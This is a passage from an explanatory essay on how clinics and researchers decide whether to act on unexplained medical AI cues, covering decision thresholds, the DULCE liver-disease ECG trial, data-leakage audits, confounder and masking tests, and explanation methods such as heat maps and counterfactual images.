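| 25% | 4% | Break-even | No |
| 50% | 6% | Yes | No |
| 100% | 10% | Yes | No |

More proof that the cue is real would therefore not justify the treatment. The developers would have to raise the cut-off so that a larger share of flags are right, or add a second test between the flag and the treatment. For the blood test, further evidence matters only if it could push confidence in the cue below 25%. A clinic whose experts' estimates range from 40% to 80% can go ahead with the blood test without resolving their disagreement.

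Using the same cue to withhold care requires more confidence. Suppose 12 of 600 people are ill. If the cue holds, the network flags 100 people, including 10 of the 12, and the other 500 have a 0.4% risk of being ill. If the cue is worthless, their risk is 2%, the same as everyone else's. Suppose also that the clinic currently gives everyone a different test, which is worth doing whenever the risk is above 1%. It should skip that test for unflagged people only if their risk, averaged over both possibilities according to its confidence in the cue, is below 1%. This requires confidence above 62.5%. A clinic that was 50% confident should therefore order the blood test for flagged people but keep giving the other test to the rest.

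The confidence figure is the weak part of this method because the assessor has to judge, rather than measure, how confident to be that a cue isn't a shortcut. A clinic with good records can measure the other inputs, but the builders of a monitor for AI deception often lack even a base rate. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* suggests that when the evidence leaves several credible possibilities open, the assessor should instead ask whether the action remains justified under each of them, which doesn't require a confidence figure.

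On a strict reading, that would rule out the blood test as long as anyone could credibly argue that the cue was worthless, because the chance of illness would then be 2%, below the 4% threshold. This seems too cautious when the worst result is some needless blood tests. Such caution makes more sense for an irreversible treatment, where a wrong guess at the probability could do lasting harm.

### Four things that may need proof

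"The cue works" can mean several things, and evidence for one is often weak evidence for another. *Hidden Signals in Serum Protein Electrophoresis* (Biagioli, Lanzilao and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes four of them. The paper is about a blood test that separates the proteins in a sample and plots them as a curve. Specialists read the curve by eye, mainly looking for a spike from a single antibody-like protein, which can be a sign of blood cancer. An AI system can also analyse the numbers behind the curve and might respond to features too faint for anyone to see.

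| What needs proof | Question | Evidence that would help |
|---|---|---|
| Analytical validity (reliable measurement) | Do the feature and the score stay much the same when someone repeats the measurement? | Repeat samples, and tests on the different machines and settings that clinics will use |
| Biological validity (a biological link) | Does the feature come from the process that people say it comes from? | Independent measurements of that process, and checks on rival explanations |
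| Clinical validity (prediction of the target) | Does the score identify the condition in the people it is meant for? | A test of the fixed model on a new, representative group, against a suitable reference |
| Clinical utility (benefit from use) | Does using the score improve care? | A comparison of care with the system and care without it |

Biagioli and colleagues don't insist that researchers prove these in a fixed order, or that every use needs all four. They write that an incomplete understanding of the mechanism does not rule out clinical validity, but it does limit what people may claim. If nobody has traced a feature to its source, they recommend calling it a "computational signature of uncertain biological origin".

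By this standard, there is some evidence of a biological link behind the liver network's score. The score rises with the severity of the disease, according to Mayo Clinic's *Convolutional neural network detects and estimates severity of cirrhosis using ECG findings* (2022), and the network did about as well after the researchers also matched patients and controls for other illnesses. Scarring can raise the pressure around the liver, and a Mayo Clinic announcement suggests that this may in turn affect the heart. None of this shows that the network responds to scarring rather than to something that often accompanies it, but a clinic that only wants to know whom to test doesn't need to settle that.

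Analytical validity is easy to overlook. Biagioli and colleagues want the feature to be reproducible as well as the network's scores, because a feature that is informative in one laboratory may vanish when another uses a different machine or processes the signal differently. Smoothing out noise, for example, could remove the detail that the model depends on. A clinic that only checks whether a patient gets similar scores on two recordings made the same day could miss this. Researchers can hardly test a feature that nobody has identified, so for an unexplained cue they can only vary the machine and the processing and see whether the output remains stable.

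One of the systems that Biagioli and colleagues review illustrates why clinical validity doesn't guarantee utility. It caught about 95% of samples with the suspicious spike, while specialists reading the curves caught 69%. It also wrongly flagged 907 of the 6,963 samples that a confirmatory test had found negative, while the specialists wrongly flagged 242. A laboratory that adopted it would find more true cases but also send many more negative samples for confirmation. Some of the extra true cases would be very small spikes, and nobody knows whether finding them improves anyone's health.

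It also matters whether the unexplained part of a system adds anything. Biagioli and colleagues propose comparing three models on the same patients. The first uses only routine clinical and laboratory information, the second adds the conventional reading of the test, and the third adds the features the AI extracts. For the liver, the first model might use age, weight, diabetes and ordinary blood results, the second would add the standard ECG measurements, and the third would add the network's score. If the third did no better than the second, a clinic could use the second and avoid relying on an unexplained cue.

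### The DULCE trial

The DULCE trial partly measured clinical utility. When a patient's ECG was positive, the clinician received an email recommending a test for liver scarring. The trial used the retrained version of the network, which Olofson and colleagues report was trained on ECGs from 12,930 people with cirrhosis and 64,577 without. The retrained version had an AUROC of 0.858, lower than the original's 0.908.

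The researchers randomised 98 care teams at 45 primary care practices in Minnesota and Wisconsin, giving the alerts to about half and leaving the others to work as usual. Randomising whole teams is a common precaution in trials like this, because a doctor who received alerts about some patients might start looking for liver disease in the rest. The trial covered 15,596 adults who had an ECG for any reason and no known cirrhosis. Clinicians consented to take part, but the researchers never contacted patients or sought their consent.

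Every Monday the researchers ran the network on the previous week's ECGs, and on Tuesday they emailed the clinicians whose patients had scored above the cut-off. They had set the cut-off to flag about 15–18% of patients, and it flagged just over 17%. In the email, they suggested considering the patient's other risks, such as diabetes and obesity, before ordering a test. If a clinician hadn't ordered the suggested blood test after a week, the researchers sent a survey to find out why. The main outcome was a new diagnosis of advanced liver disease within 180 days of the ECG.

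Boateng and Duong report these results:

| Newly diagnosed within 180 days | With alerts | Usual care |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced liver disease, all patients | 1.0% | 0.5% |
| Advanced liver disease, flagged patients | 4.4% | 1.1% |
| Any liver scarring, all patients | 1.7% | 0.5% |
| Any liver scarring, flagged patients | 8.4% | 1.1% |

Among flagged patients, the alerts raised the rate of diagnosis of advanced disease by 3.3 percentage points, or one extra diagnosis for about every 30 flags. Clinicians did not act on every alert, so the number of blood tests per extra diagnosis would have been lower. About 85% of the newly identified patients had no symptoms.

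The doubling among all patients is an imprecise estimate. The odds ratio was 2.09, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.22 to 3.55, so the data are compatible with anything from a 22% increase in the odds to more than a tripling.

The usual-care teams provide a separate check on the cue. Their clinicians never saw the flags, so the emails can't explain why flagged patients were still about three times as likely as the others to be diagnosed with advanced disease (1.1% against roughly 0.4%, working back from the published percentages). The network was identifying people at higher risk. Obesity and diabetes might explain the difference, if they affect the heart trace and also make doctors more likely to check the liver.

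Boateng and Duong note that incomplete adherence to the alerts probably made the effect look smaller. About 96% of the patients were White, and all of them belonged to one health system, so the results provide little evidence for hospitals with different patients. The blood tests and scans used to confirm the disease can also misclassify patients near the diagnostic cutoff.

The trial's most serious limit is that its end point was a diagnosis, so it did not measure B, the benefit of acting when a person is sick, which the threshold formula requires. If an earlier diagnosis made no difference to patients, B would be zero, the threshold would be 100%, and no cue would be accurate enough to justify the blood test.

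B is probably well above zero. Olofson and colleagues point out that treating viral hepatitis or alcohol problems may delay or prevent the worst stages of the disease, and that certain beta-blockers reduce internal bleeding and fluid build-up in people whose cirrhosis has not yet caused complications. But this evidence comes from patients who were diagnosed in other ways and may have had more to gain from treatment. The Mayo Clinic plans to follow the newly diagnosed patients for two years. David Rushlow, a family doctor who worked on the trial, said in the clinic's announcement that the technology "may have saved lives" in some cases. Only a trial that counted liver failure or deaths could show whether it did.

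DULCE therefore gives a similar health system good reason to use the alerts to prompt a blood test, if it has the staff to follow them up. It doesn't support starting treatment based on a flag alone, since more than nine in ten flagged patients received no diagnosis of advanced disease. It also doesn't support telling unflagged patients that their livers are healthy, because the researchers didn't systematically test those patients.

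It also leaves open whether the unexplained cue was necessary. The comparison was with usual care. An email about every patient over 40 with diabetes, or with a worrying score on routine blood tests, might have found as many cases. Researchers would have to compare the two kinds of email directly to find out.

An earlier trial of another ECG network suggests that alerts need not greatly increase testing. *The emerging role of artificial intelligence enabled electrocardiograms in healthcare* reports that the alerts raised diagnoses of a weak heart pump from 1.6% to 2.1% in a trial of 22,641 patients. The number of heart ultrasounds did not differ significantly between the groups, so the alerts seem to have helped doctors better choose whom to scan.

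### The cost of waiting for more proof

Doug Simonetto, the liver specialist who led DULCE, said in HCPLive's *Improving Early Liver Disease Diagnosis With AI ECG, With Doug Simonetto, MD* (2026) that most patients come to doctors with symptoms of advanced disease, when it is often too late to change its course. He also said that studies must still show that such tools improve outcomes, and warned that adopting them too early could burden clinicians without a clear benefit.

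The trial gives a rough idea of the trade-off. If its results carried over to a health system where 100,000 people a year have an ECG, waiting another year would mean about 500 fewer diagnoses of advanced liver disease within 180 days, while going ahead would give clinicians about 17,000 flags to deal with. Many of the 500 would get a diagnosis later anyway. Because cirrhosis usually develops over many years, a few months' delay may make little difference to most of them, though it could matter a great deal to those close to a serious bleed.

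The blood test example can show when waiting is worthwhile. If the harm of a needless test counts as one unit, a 4% threshold implies that testing a sick person brings a benefit of 24 units. Testing a flagged person then gains 1.5 units on average if the cue holds (10% × 24 − 90% × 1) and loses 0.5 if the cue is worthless. At 50% confidence that the cue holds, testing everyone flagged gains an average of 0.5 units per person.

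Now suppose a perfect study could reveal whether the cue holds. The clinic would then test flagged people only if the cue held, which at 50% confidence is worth an expected 0.75 units per person. The study therefore adds 0.25 units for each person flagged later, but if the clinic tests no one while the study runs, it gives up 0.5 units for each person flagged during that time. A one-year pause would be worthwhile only if the clinic then used the result for more than two years.

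It is better still to do both. If the clinic can order the blood tests while it studies the cue, it gets the gain now and the knowledge later. DULCE did something like this by giving the alerts to half the teams and keeping the others for comparison. But once every team has the alerts, no team is left for comparison, and a practice that began as a trial may continue whatever the results.

Waiting has no downside for the treatment with a 25% threshold, because treating flagged people does more harm than good even if the cue is real.

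People may also demand too much proof because they mind the harm they cause more than the harm they allow. De Rooij and colleagues found that the calculated thresholds for treating tuberculosis were mostly around a 2–3% probability of disease, whereas doctors typically said they would not treat below 20–50%. This may be because the doctors gave more weight to a death caused by needless treatment than to one caused by untreated disease. They weren't necessarily wrong, because the calculations leave out things doctors have to consider, such as the pressure on scarce resources. But a hospital that waits for more proof about an unexplained cue should count the patients it misses in the meantime, just as it would count those harmed by a false alarm.

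## Testing whether the cue is real or a shortcut

In the blood-test example, the clinic's decision depended on how confident it was that the cue holds. Before the system affects anyone's care, researchers can raise or lower that confidence using scans and traces that hospitals have already stored, mostly by trying to prove that the cue is a shortcut.

Medical imaging networks have often learned shortcuts. *AI pitfalls and what not to do* describes COVID-19 models that, like the pneumonia network that recognised hospitals, learned which institution an image came from instead of features of the disease. Some of them relied on markings, such as the letters that radiographers place beside the body to label left and right. In 2024 a team at Dartmouth trained networks to predict from knee X-rays whether people ate refried beans or drank beer, and the networks did somewhat better than chance. Nobody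 believes that a knee shows what someone eats, but the X-rays came from several clinics, and a network that can tell clinics apart, or men from women, can roughly guess diet.

People immediately doubted the claim about beans because it was absurd. The claim that a heart trace can reveal liver disease is plausible enough that a shortcut could go unnoticed, so testing for shortcuts has to be routine.

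### Leaks between training and test data

The easiest check is whether the test data are separate from the training data. Both sets may contain the same image, or different images of the same patient. The label can also leak into the image. An X-ray of a collapsed lung, for instance, may show the drain that a doctor has already inserted to treat it.

Vangala, Guda and colleagues (2026), in *Scores That Hold, Benchmarks That Leak*, audited the public collections of brain MRI scans behind much of the research on tumour detection. In the most widely used one, 28.8% of the test images had a near-identical twin in the training set. Some researchers had used a second collection as an external test, but 82.9% of its images were already in the first. The overlap of patients was worse. One of the original sources held 3,064 images from only 233 people, and 95.5% of the test images that the auditors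 could trace to a patient had a companion from the same patient in the training set. (They could trace only about one in eight.)

To look for leaked labels, researchers trained a simple model only on file properties, such as file size and image dimensions. It distinguished scans with tumours from scans without them with a balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity) of 0.959, compared with 0.989 for the best neural network, which used the scans themselves. The file properties worked because the tumour-free scans came from a different source. The neural networks never receive these properties, so this doesn't prove that they relied on the source. But the pixels probably carry traces of the source too, so a high score on this collection can't show whether a network detects tumours or sources.

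Removing the duplicated test images raised the networks' scores by only 0.009 on average. Anyone who ran only that check might have concluded that the collection was sound. Even passing every check for leaks would show only that the test images are new to the network, and new images can contain the same shortcut as the training images.

### New hospitals and new machines

The next step is to run the finished model on images from hospitals that contributed no training data. The race-recognition study that MIT EECS described is a good example for this and the later steps, because the researchers tested several explanations and none fully explained the result.

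*AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* (Gichoya, Bhimireddy and colleagues, 2022) tested whether neural networks could predict patients' self-reported race from medical images, which radiologists generally consider impossible. The researchers treat self-reported race as a social category, not a biological one. They used nine collections of images. Three were large sets of chest X-rays from Boston, Stanford and Emory University in Atlanta, covering about 209,000 patients. The rest were chest CT scans, mammograms, and X-rays of hands and necks.

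| Images | AUROC, same collection | AUROC, other collections |
|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 0.97–0.99 | 0.91–0.98 |
| Chest CT, whole scan | 0.96 | 0.87–0.90 |
| Neck X-rays | 0.91 | Not tested |
| Hand X-rays | 0.87 | Not tested |
| Mammograms | 0.81 | Not tested |

The chest X-ray networks lost little accuracy when they were tested on images from other hospitals. This rules out a metal token, or anything else peculiar to one hospital, as the main explanation for their performance. Something the hospitals have in common could still explain it.

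Researchers also have to check that the images in an external test are new to the model. This is getting harder because many developers now start from an image encoder, a general-purpose network that others have already trained on large public collections. *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* (Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues, 2026) reports that the training images for one such encoder, RAD-DINO, included 91% of the study's own chest X-ray test images. The encoder was trained on them without their labels, which is less serious than a leaked diagnosis but still means the test images were not new to it.

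### Taking suspected confounders one at a time

Suppose someone suspects that the networks infer race from body weight. They could test how well the networks do among people of similar weight, and how well weight alone predicts race.

Gichoya and colleagues tested whether image networks that predicted race from X-rays were relying on body build, disease, age or sex. Within groups of similar body-mass index (BMI), the networks' AUROC stayed between 0.92 and 0.99. It was also above 0.9 on X-rays with no sign of disease, and about the same for men and women and for different ages. BMI alone predicted race with an AUROC of 0.55, and the list of diagnoses reached at most 0.61. A model given age, sex, disease and body build together reached 0.65, far below the image networks.

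One of their results fits less well. A network they trained on data in which each racial group had the same mix of diseases had an AUROC of 0.75. The balanced training set may have been smaller, or disease may matter more than the other tests suggest.

The same tests gave a different result for heart ultrasound. In *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging*, Duffy, Clarke and colleagues (2022) found that networks predicted race only modestly well from the videos, and that a list of the patients' other illnesses did about as well, with an AUROC of 0.62. They then changed the mix of patients so that race was increasingly correlated with age or sex. The AUROC for race ranged from 0.53, almost chance, to 0.85, about how well a network can predict age or sex from the same videos. The networks were probably predicting race mostly from age, sex and illness.

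Bachina, Garin and colleagues (2023), in *Not So Black and White*, tried something similar with chest X-rays and concluded that race prediction there may also work mainly through confounders, but confounders seem to play a smaller role in their results. Going from one extreme mix of sexes to the opposite one lowered the AUROC from about 0.93 to 0.87, and doing the same with age lowered it to 0.85. The AUROC would have fallen much further if the network had merely inferred race from sex.

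A confounder that predicts poorly on its own can't be fully ruled out, because the image may contain more detail about it than the recorded variable does. For example, a scan shows where fat is, which BMI doesn't capture.

Matching patients is a stricter form of the same test. Sharma (2026), in *Shortcut or Overlap?*, used it to separate two explanations that earlier audits had confused. Networks that detect glaucoma from photographs of the retina usually do worse when researchers remove information about age and sex from their internal features. The networks may be using age as a stand-in for glaucoma, which is more common in older people. Or glaucoma and ageing may change the eye in similar ways, so that removing information about one removes some information about the other. Sharma paired each patient with a healthy person of nearly the same age, so that age no longer predicted the diagnosis,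 and removed the information again. On one collection, removing it had lowered AUROC by up to 0.09 before matching but had no detectable effect afterwards, so the networks had been using age as a shortcut.

They could still detect glaucoma in the matched eyes, with AUROCs of 0.72 to 0.80. A single model can therefore use both a real cue and a shortcut, and the headline figure combines the two. For an enlarged heart on chest X-rays, matching on age alone left a small drop in performance that looked like real biology until Sharma matched on sex as well. Tests of this kind cover only the confounders that somebody thought of and recorded.

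Researchers can also group patients by how strongly the available information already pointed to the diagnosis, since a single average may hide differences between the groups. *Revisiting Performance Claims for Chest X-Ray Models Using Clinical Context* (2025) reports an AUROC for a partly collapsed lung of 0.831 in the quarter of patients for whom the finding was least likely beforehand, and 0.738 in the quarter for whom it was most likely.

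### Masking, cropping and filtering the input

If a model still works when researchers remove the part of the image that should matter, its cue lies somewhere else.

Lee, Puyol-Antón and colleagues (2025), in *An investigation into the causes of race bias*, trained a network to tell Black from White participants on heart MRI scans. All the scans came from one scanner, and the researchers had matched the 436 participants on age and sex. The network was right 95.9% of the time. It was still right 91.3% of the time when they blurred out the heart, but accuracy fell to 55.4%, close to chance, when they cropped the image to the heart alone. So the cue was mostly outside the heart. Heat maps, which can suggest where to look for a cue, highlighted the fat under the skin and faint artefacts of the scanning process.

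Chest X-rays gave no such clear answer. *Reading Race* (Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues, 2021), an earlier version of the Gichoya study, describes tests in which the researchers divided each X-ray into nine squares. Blanking out any one square made almost no difference. Training on a single square gave AUROCs of up to 0.88, and only the bottom middle square, at 0.60, was nearly useless.

Filtering didn't isolate the cue either. Gichoya and colleagues used one filter that keeps only broad shapes and another that keeps only fine texture. Performance held up until the first filter had badly blurred the images, and it held up under the second even when radiologists could no longer tell that the image was an X-ray. Shrinking the images to 160 by 160 pixels left the AUROC above 0.95, and at 4 by 4 pixels performance was still better than chance. Adding noise lowered the AUROC to 0.74–0.80.

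These tests rule out a local mark, such as a letter in the corner, but they don't show that the cue is biological. The exposure of an X-ray and the software that processes it also affect every part of the image, so either could produce a cue that passes the tests.

Some suspected shortcuts are also harder to test by altering the input than others. Researchers can erase a pacemaker from an X-ray, but *Weight Space Correlation Analysis* (2025) points out that it is hard to do the equivalent for the type of scanner. The alteration may also introduce a new cue. For example, a mask that hides everything except the lungs creates sharp edges, which a network could use instead.

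### Negative controls

A negative control is a test in which the model should find nothing. If it finds something, either the data contain a shortcut or the test is faulty.

The beans and the model given only file properties were negative controls. Lee and colleagues' scans with the heart blurred out would be a negative control for any claim that the network uses the heart to predict race. Another kind is to shuffle the labels, as Wu and Zhang did with their photographs of faces. For the liver network, researchers could train a copy to predict something a heartbeat can't contain, such as which of two identical clinics recorded the trace. If the copy succeeded, that would mean the traces carry information about how they were recorded.

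The tests need controls too. Vangala and colleagues first looked for duplicates with a standard image-matching method. They checked it on a collection of chest X-rays that had no duplicates between its training and test sets, and it still flagged 93% of the test images because chest X-rays all look much alike. They then switched to a stricter method. Sharma had the opposite worry, that a test might find no biological overlap because it was unable to detect one. To check this, Sharma planted an artificial overlap in the data and confirmed that the test detected it.

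A model that passes its negative controls has not produced a false result from those inputs. Each control tests for one kind of error, and people choose controls based on the shortcuts they already know about.

### How much acquisition settings explain

Gichoya and colleagues thought that differences in how hospitals take images could not explain their result, because networks trained on images from a single type of machine, or a single hospital, did about as well. They also pointed out that all patients in two of the large collections had gone through the same locations and processes, "presumably independently of race".

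That last assumption is doubtful. In a chest X-ray, the beam usually passes from back to front if the patient can stand, and from front to back at the bedside. If patients in one racial group are more often too ill to stand, the direction of the beam, called the view, carries information about race even within one hospital. *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness* (Sutariya and Petersen, 2026) cites a 2024 study by Lotter as finding that settings such as the view contribute heavily to race recognition. Lotfinia and colleagues report that Lotter narrowed a racial gap in missed diagnoses by setting a separate cut-off for each view.

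However, settings don't seem to be the whole explanation. In *Ability of artificial intelligence to identify self-reported race in chest x-ray*, Burns, Zaiman and colleagues (2023) restricted one experiment to a single model of X-ray machine, then also held the voltage and exposure fixed. The AUROC was 0.99 in both cases. They did not control for the view, but the machine is a mobile unit, and those mostly take the bedside view.

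The same researchers discarded the images and kept only a count of how many pixels had each shade of grey. These counts predicted race with an AUROC of 0.77 at best, on data pooled from all their hospitals. On the Boston collection alone the figure was about 0.6, so part of the pooled result may reflect differences between hospitals. Shades of grey also depend on both body build and the machine. The follow-ups have found several things that contribute to race recognition in chest X-rays, but no feature or combination of features that accounts for it.

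### When a real cue is unwanted

Even if the race cue passed every test and were a stable property of the images at every hospital and on every machine, it could still do harm in a model meant to detect pneumonia.

If Black patients in the training data had less recorded pneumonia, perhaps because doctors had missed more of it, a model could improve its score by predicting lower risk for Black patients. It would repeat the doctors' mistakes, and tests against the same records would count those mistakes as correct answers. Gichoya and colleagues warn that radiologists wouldn't notice, because they can't see race in an X-ray. *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs* explains that wrongly declaring someone healthy is particularly harmful because the patient gets no treatment when they need it.

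*Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) stresses that a model that can read race from an image does not necessarily use race to diagnose. To find out whether it does, the paper recommends changing the suspected factor while keeping the clinical content the same, and seeing whether the prediction changes. Nobody knows how to do that cleanly for race in a chest X-ray, because nobody knows which pixels to change.

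The indirect evidence on whether diagnostic models use demographic information is mixed. MIT News (2024) reports that the models best at predicting demographics also had the largest gaps in accuracy between groups, which suggests that they use it. But Sutariya and Petersen cite work by Glocker and colleagues in which models trained to diagnose disease contained about as much information about race as a model trained on ordinary photographs. This gives little reason to think that learning to diagnose involved learning race.

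Comparing AUROCs between groups won't show whether the cue is real or a shortcut, because a model can rank patients equally well within each group and still give one group higher scores overall. Lotfinia and colleagues tested 117 chest X-ray models at each of two hospitals and found no significant racial difference in AUROC for any of them. But every model used one cut-off for everybody, and at one hospital 107 of the 117 raised significantly more false alarms in some racial groups than in others. The typical gap was 12 extra false alarms per 100 X-rays without the finding. Patients in the higher-scoring group get the extra false alarms whether the higher scores come from race itself or from something else that differs between the groups, such as general health.

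Cropping images can remove the cue to some extent. Sutariya and Petersen cropped X-rays to a box around the lungs before training a diagnostic model. At a hospital outside the training data, this made race harder to predict from the model's internal features (AUROC fell from 0.623 to 0.593) and hardly changed the AUROC for diagnosis. At the training hospital, cropping made no difference to how well race could be predicted.

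### Shortcuts that every test site shares

Suppose radiographers at every hospital in a country X-ray 80% of pneumonia patients in bed, but only 30% of other patients. A model that detects only whether the patient is in bed would have an AUROC of 0.75 at every hospital. Each new test would appear to confirm that the model detects pneumonia, and testing it at a hundred hospitals instead of two would not expose the shortcut.

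Duffy and colleagues acknowledge that the two hospitals in their ultrasound study mostly used the same make and model of machine, so a network could have done well at both by relying on features particular to that machine. Hospitals also share manufacturers, guidelines and habits about whom to test.

Researchers can expose a shared shortcut by testing the model where the association breaks. The pneumonia model's score would fall to 0.5 if they tested it only on bedside X-rays, or at a hospital that X-rays everyone standing up. They should therefore choose test sites that work differently, since adding a dozen similar hospitals would reveal little.

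Both of those tests are easier to plan if someone already suspects the view. Scanning the same people twice, on different machines or in different positions, depends less on guessing the shortcut beforehand. If the score changes although the patient hasn't, the model is responding to something about the recording. Hospitals could also assign patients to machines at random, so that the choice of machine can't depend on how ill someone is. Stored data rarely include repeat scans or random assignment, so researchers usually have to collect new recordings, which they can do alongside tests on live cases.

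The liver network could have a shared shortcut of this sort. Its training traces came from people in the last week before a transplant, and at any transplant centre many of them were probably in hospital and taking drugs that the comparison group was not. The fall in scores after the operation rules out a fixed trait of the patient, but most patients have gone home and changed their drugs by then, which could also explain the fall. The matching for other illnesses is some reassurance, though it doesn't account for who was in hospital. The usual-care results from DULCE are better evidence against a shortcut, because those patients came from primary care.

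A more direct test would be to run the network on people with healthy livers who are about to receive a kidney. If it flagged many of them, it would be detecting serious illness or its treatment rather than anything specific to the liver.

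## Looking for an explanation and judging what it adds

Shortcut tests can rule out particular suspicions about a cue without revealing what the cue is, so researchers also look for an explanation of the model. Suppose they conclude that the liver network relies on QTc, the heartbeat interval that cirrhosis tends to lengthen. This explanation matches the model if the network's score depends on QTc. It is true of the world if cirrhosis affects QTc in the way the researchers propose. It improves decisions if doctors who know about it give their patients better care. An explanation can meet one of these conditions without meeting the others.

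Much of the research is on neural networks that can tell a man's retina from a woman's in a photograph, which ophthalmologists can't do. This ability has little medical value, but hospitals record nearly every patient's sex, so researchers have plenty of images with known answers.

### Heat maps and feature attribution

A heat map colours the parts of an image that most influenced the model's output. One popular method, Grad-CAM, uses a late layer of the network that preserves a rough layout of the image. It calculates how sensitive the output is to each part of that layer and overlays the result on the original image.

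Feature attribution does something similar for models whose inputs have names, such as age or blood pressure. Shapley values are one example. Another method, LIME, makes many slightly altered copies of a single case, records the model's output for each, and fits a simple formula that approximates the model for cases like that one. Feature attribution is less informative for photographs, because the inputs are pixels, which mean nothing individually.

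Heat maps show where a cue is but not what it is. In *AI-Assisted identification of sex-specific patterns in diabetic retinopathy using retinal fundus images*, Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues (2025) trained networks to tell the sex of people with diabetic eye disease. They matched the men and women on age, ethnicity, blood sugar and severity of disease, and the better network had an AUROC of 0.75. Its heat maps mostly highlighted the centre of the retina in women, and the optic disc (where the nerve leaves the eye) and outer blood vessels in men. The researchers suggest that the disease may develop differently in the two sexes, but acknowledge that the maps don't identify the features the network used. A bright patch over the centre could mark swelling, colour or the pattern of the vessels.

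A heat map may not reflect how the model works either. *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2025) cites a study in which explanation methods produced reassuring results even for untrained networks.

Developers can avoid this problem by building the map into the model. *An inherently interpretable AI model improves screening speed and accuracy* (Djoumessi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes a network for diabetic eye disease that splits a photograph into small overlapping patches, scores each one for signs of disease and averages the scores. The map shows the scores used in the calculation, so it can't misrepresent how the network reached its result. The network was about as accurate as a standard one, and 96% of the regions it highlighted contained damage that ophthalmologists had marked. But the ophthalmologists already knew what such damage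 looks like. When another team used this kind of network to tell men's retinas from women's, they learned that the evidence came mainly from the optic disc in men and the centre of the retina in women, but they still couldn't say what differed there.

### Generated images

To find out what a model responds to, researchers can generate a *counterfactual image*, which shows how a picture would have to change for the model to classify it differently. *Generating Realistic Counterfactuals for Retinal Fundus and OCT Images* (2023) requires the change to be small and realistic, and the model's confidence score for the new classification to be high.

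A single counterfactual image may change several things at once. In *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets*, Lang, Yaya-Stupp and colleagues (2023) used a method called StylEx to separate these changes. They trained a classifier, then trained an image generator to reproduce each picture without changing the classifier's output, which forced the generator to preserve details that affected that output. They then turned each of the generator's internal settings up and down, kept those that changed the classifier's output most, and produced pictures in which only one attribute changed. A panel of clinicians, engineers and social scientists tried to interpret the changes.

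The method found signs that doctors already knew, such as the pale spokes of a cataract. It also showed that a classifier that detected low haemoglobin from photographs of the outside of the eye responded to thicker eyeliner. This was likely a shortcut, because low haemoglobin is common in women of reproductive age and thicker eyeliner also raised the classifier's estimate that the person was female.

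Other results were harder to interpret. More visible blood vessels behind the retina made the classifier more likely to predict "male", although earlier research had suggested the opposite. The panel thought this might be because short-sightedness or eye pigmentation differed between the men and women in the data. In chest X-rays, a higher collarbone made the classifier less likely to predict that a patient was Black. The panel had expected the opposite here too, and again found a possible reason in the make-up of the data. If a panel can account for a result in either direction, its accounts are hypotheses to test rather than explanations. In some cases the experts could see the change in the image but couldn't describe it.

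Newer methods use diffusion models, the technology behind many image generators. Žigutytė, Lenz and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Diffusion Models Provide Interpretable Explanations of Artificial Intelligence Models in Pathology*, applied one to tumour slides. For a genetic feature of some bowel cancers, they separated changes in tissue structure from changes in staining and found that structure accounted for most of the shift in the classifier's predictions. This is evidence that the classifier wasn't relying mainly on staining, which varies between laboratories, as a shortcut. They treat the images as explanations of the classifier and look for separate evidence about the biology.

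Realistic generated images can also mislead, because a generator learns which details tend to occur together and may add some that the classifier ignores. *Development and validation of an AI algorithm* reports that eye specialists could hardly tell generated retinal images from real ones. *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (2026) calculates the changes from the classifier alone, without a separate generator, and leaves for future work a test of whether clinicians find the results useful.

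### Teaching people to see the cue

If people can learn a cue, they no longer need the network to detect it. In an earlier paper, *Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method* (2023), Delavari and colleagues tried to put the retinal sex cue into words and teach it.

Researchers trained a network to tell male from female eyes using about 3,300 images of healthy eyes. It had an AUROC of 0.73 on held-out images from a Vancouver hospital. The researchers then studied heat maps, along with images altered to make the network more confident that an eye was male or female, and wrote down 14 specific guesses about how the two differ. Nine of the guesses held up on 100 new images, and five of those nine held up again on another 400.

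| Male eyes compared with female eyes | Effect size, 100 images | Effect size, 400 images |
|---|---|---|
| More vessel branches | 1.07 | 0.27 |
| More nodes in the vessel network | 0.98 | 0.30 |
| Greater total length of vessels | 0.79 | 0.21 |
| More vessel cover in the upper quarter nearest the temple | 0.61 | 0.19 |
| Darker area around the optic disc | 0.35 | 0.24 |
| Larger optic disc | 0.71 | 0.12 (not significant) |

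The effect size is the difference between the male and female averages, in standard deviations. Most effects shrank sharply in the larger sample, as often happens when researchers select the best results from a small one. Even using the number of nodes, which showed the largest verified difference, someone given one male and one female eye would pick out the male eye only about 58% of the time.

The researchers then showed people 100 pairs of retinal images, each with one from a man and one from a woman, and asked which was the man's. The 26 ophthalmologists got 51.6% right and the 31 people with no experience of such images got 52.0%, neither significantly better than chance. After about 15 minutes of training, the scores rose to 65.9% and 66.2%. Delavari and colleagues compare this to sexing day-old chicks, which seemed to require years of experience until researchers described a simple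 feature and novices quickly matched the professionals.

The training combined a description of the features with 50 practice pairs and feedback. No group practiced without the description, so practice alone may account for some of the improvement.

The percentage correct in a test with pairs is equivalent to an AUROC, so people ended up fairly close to the network that had inspired the lesson (0.66 against 0.73). But a network that other researchers trained on about 1.8 million images reached 0.97, and much of what the best networks detect in the retina remains unexplained.

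### An explanation of the model or of the world

The 400 images are evidence that men's and women's retinas differ in these five ways, but they don't show that the network uses the differences. To show that, researchers would have to alter the vessels in an image and see whether the network's answer changed. Lang and colleagues made such alterations, so they have better evidence about what their classifier responds to, but less about why it works, because they relied on a panel's interpretation.

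The two studies also found different features. Networks trained on different images may learn different cues for the same thing, so an explanation of one network may not apply to another.

Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, argue that even a perfect explanation of a perfectly reliable model would not be enough to explain the world. People judge a model's reliability by comparing its predictions with what happens, and an explanation's faithfulness by comparing it with the model. Neither comparison shows whether the model reaches its answers the way the world produces the outcomes.

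A program that looks up tides in a table can be extremely accurate. "It looks up the date and time" faithfully explains how the program works, but neither that explanation nor a more detailed one would teach anyone that the moon's gravity moves the sea.

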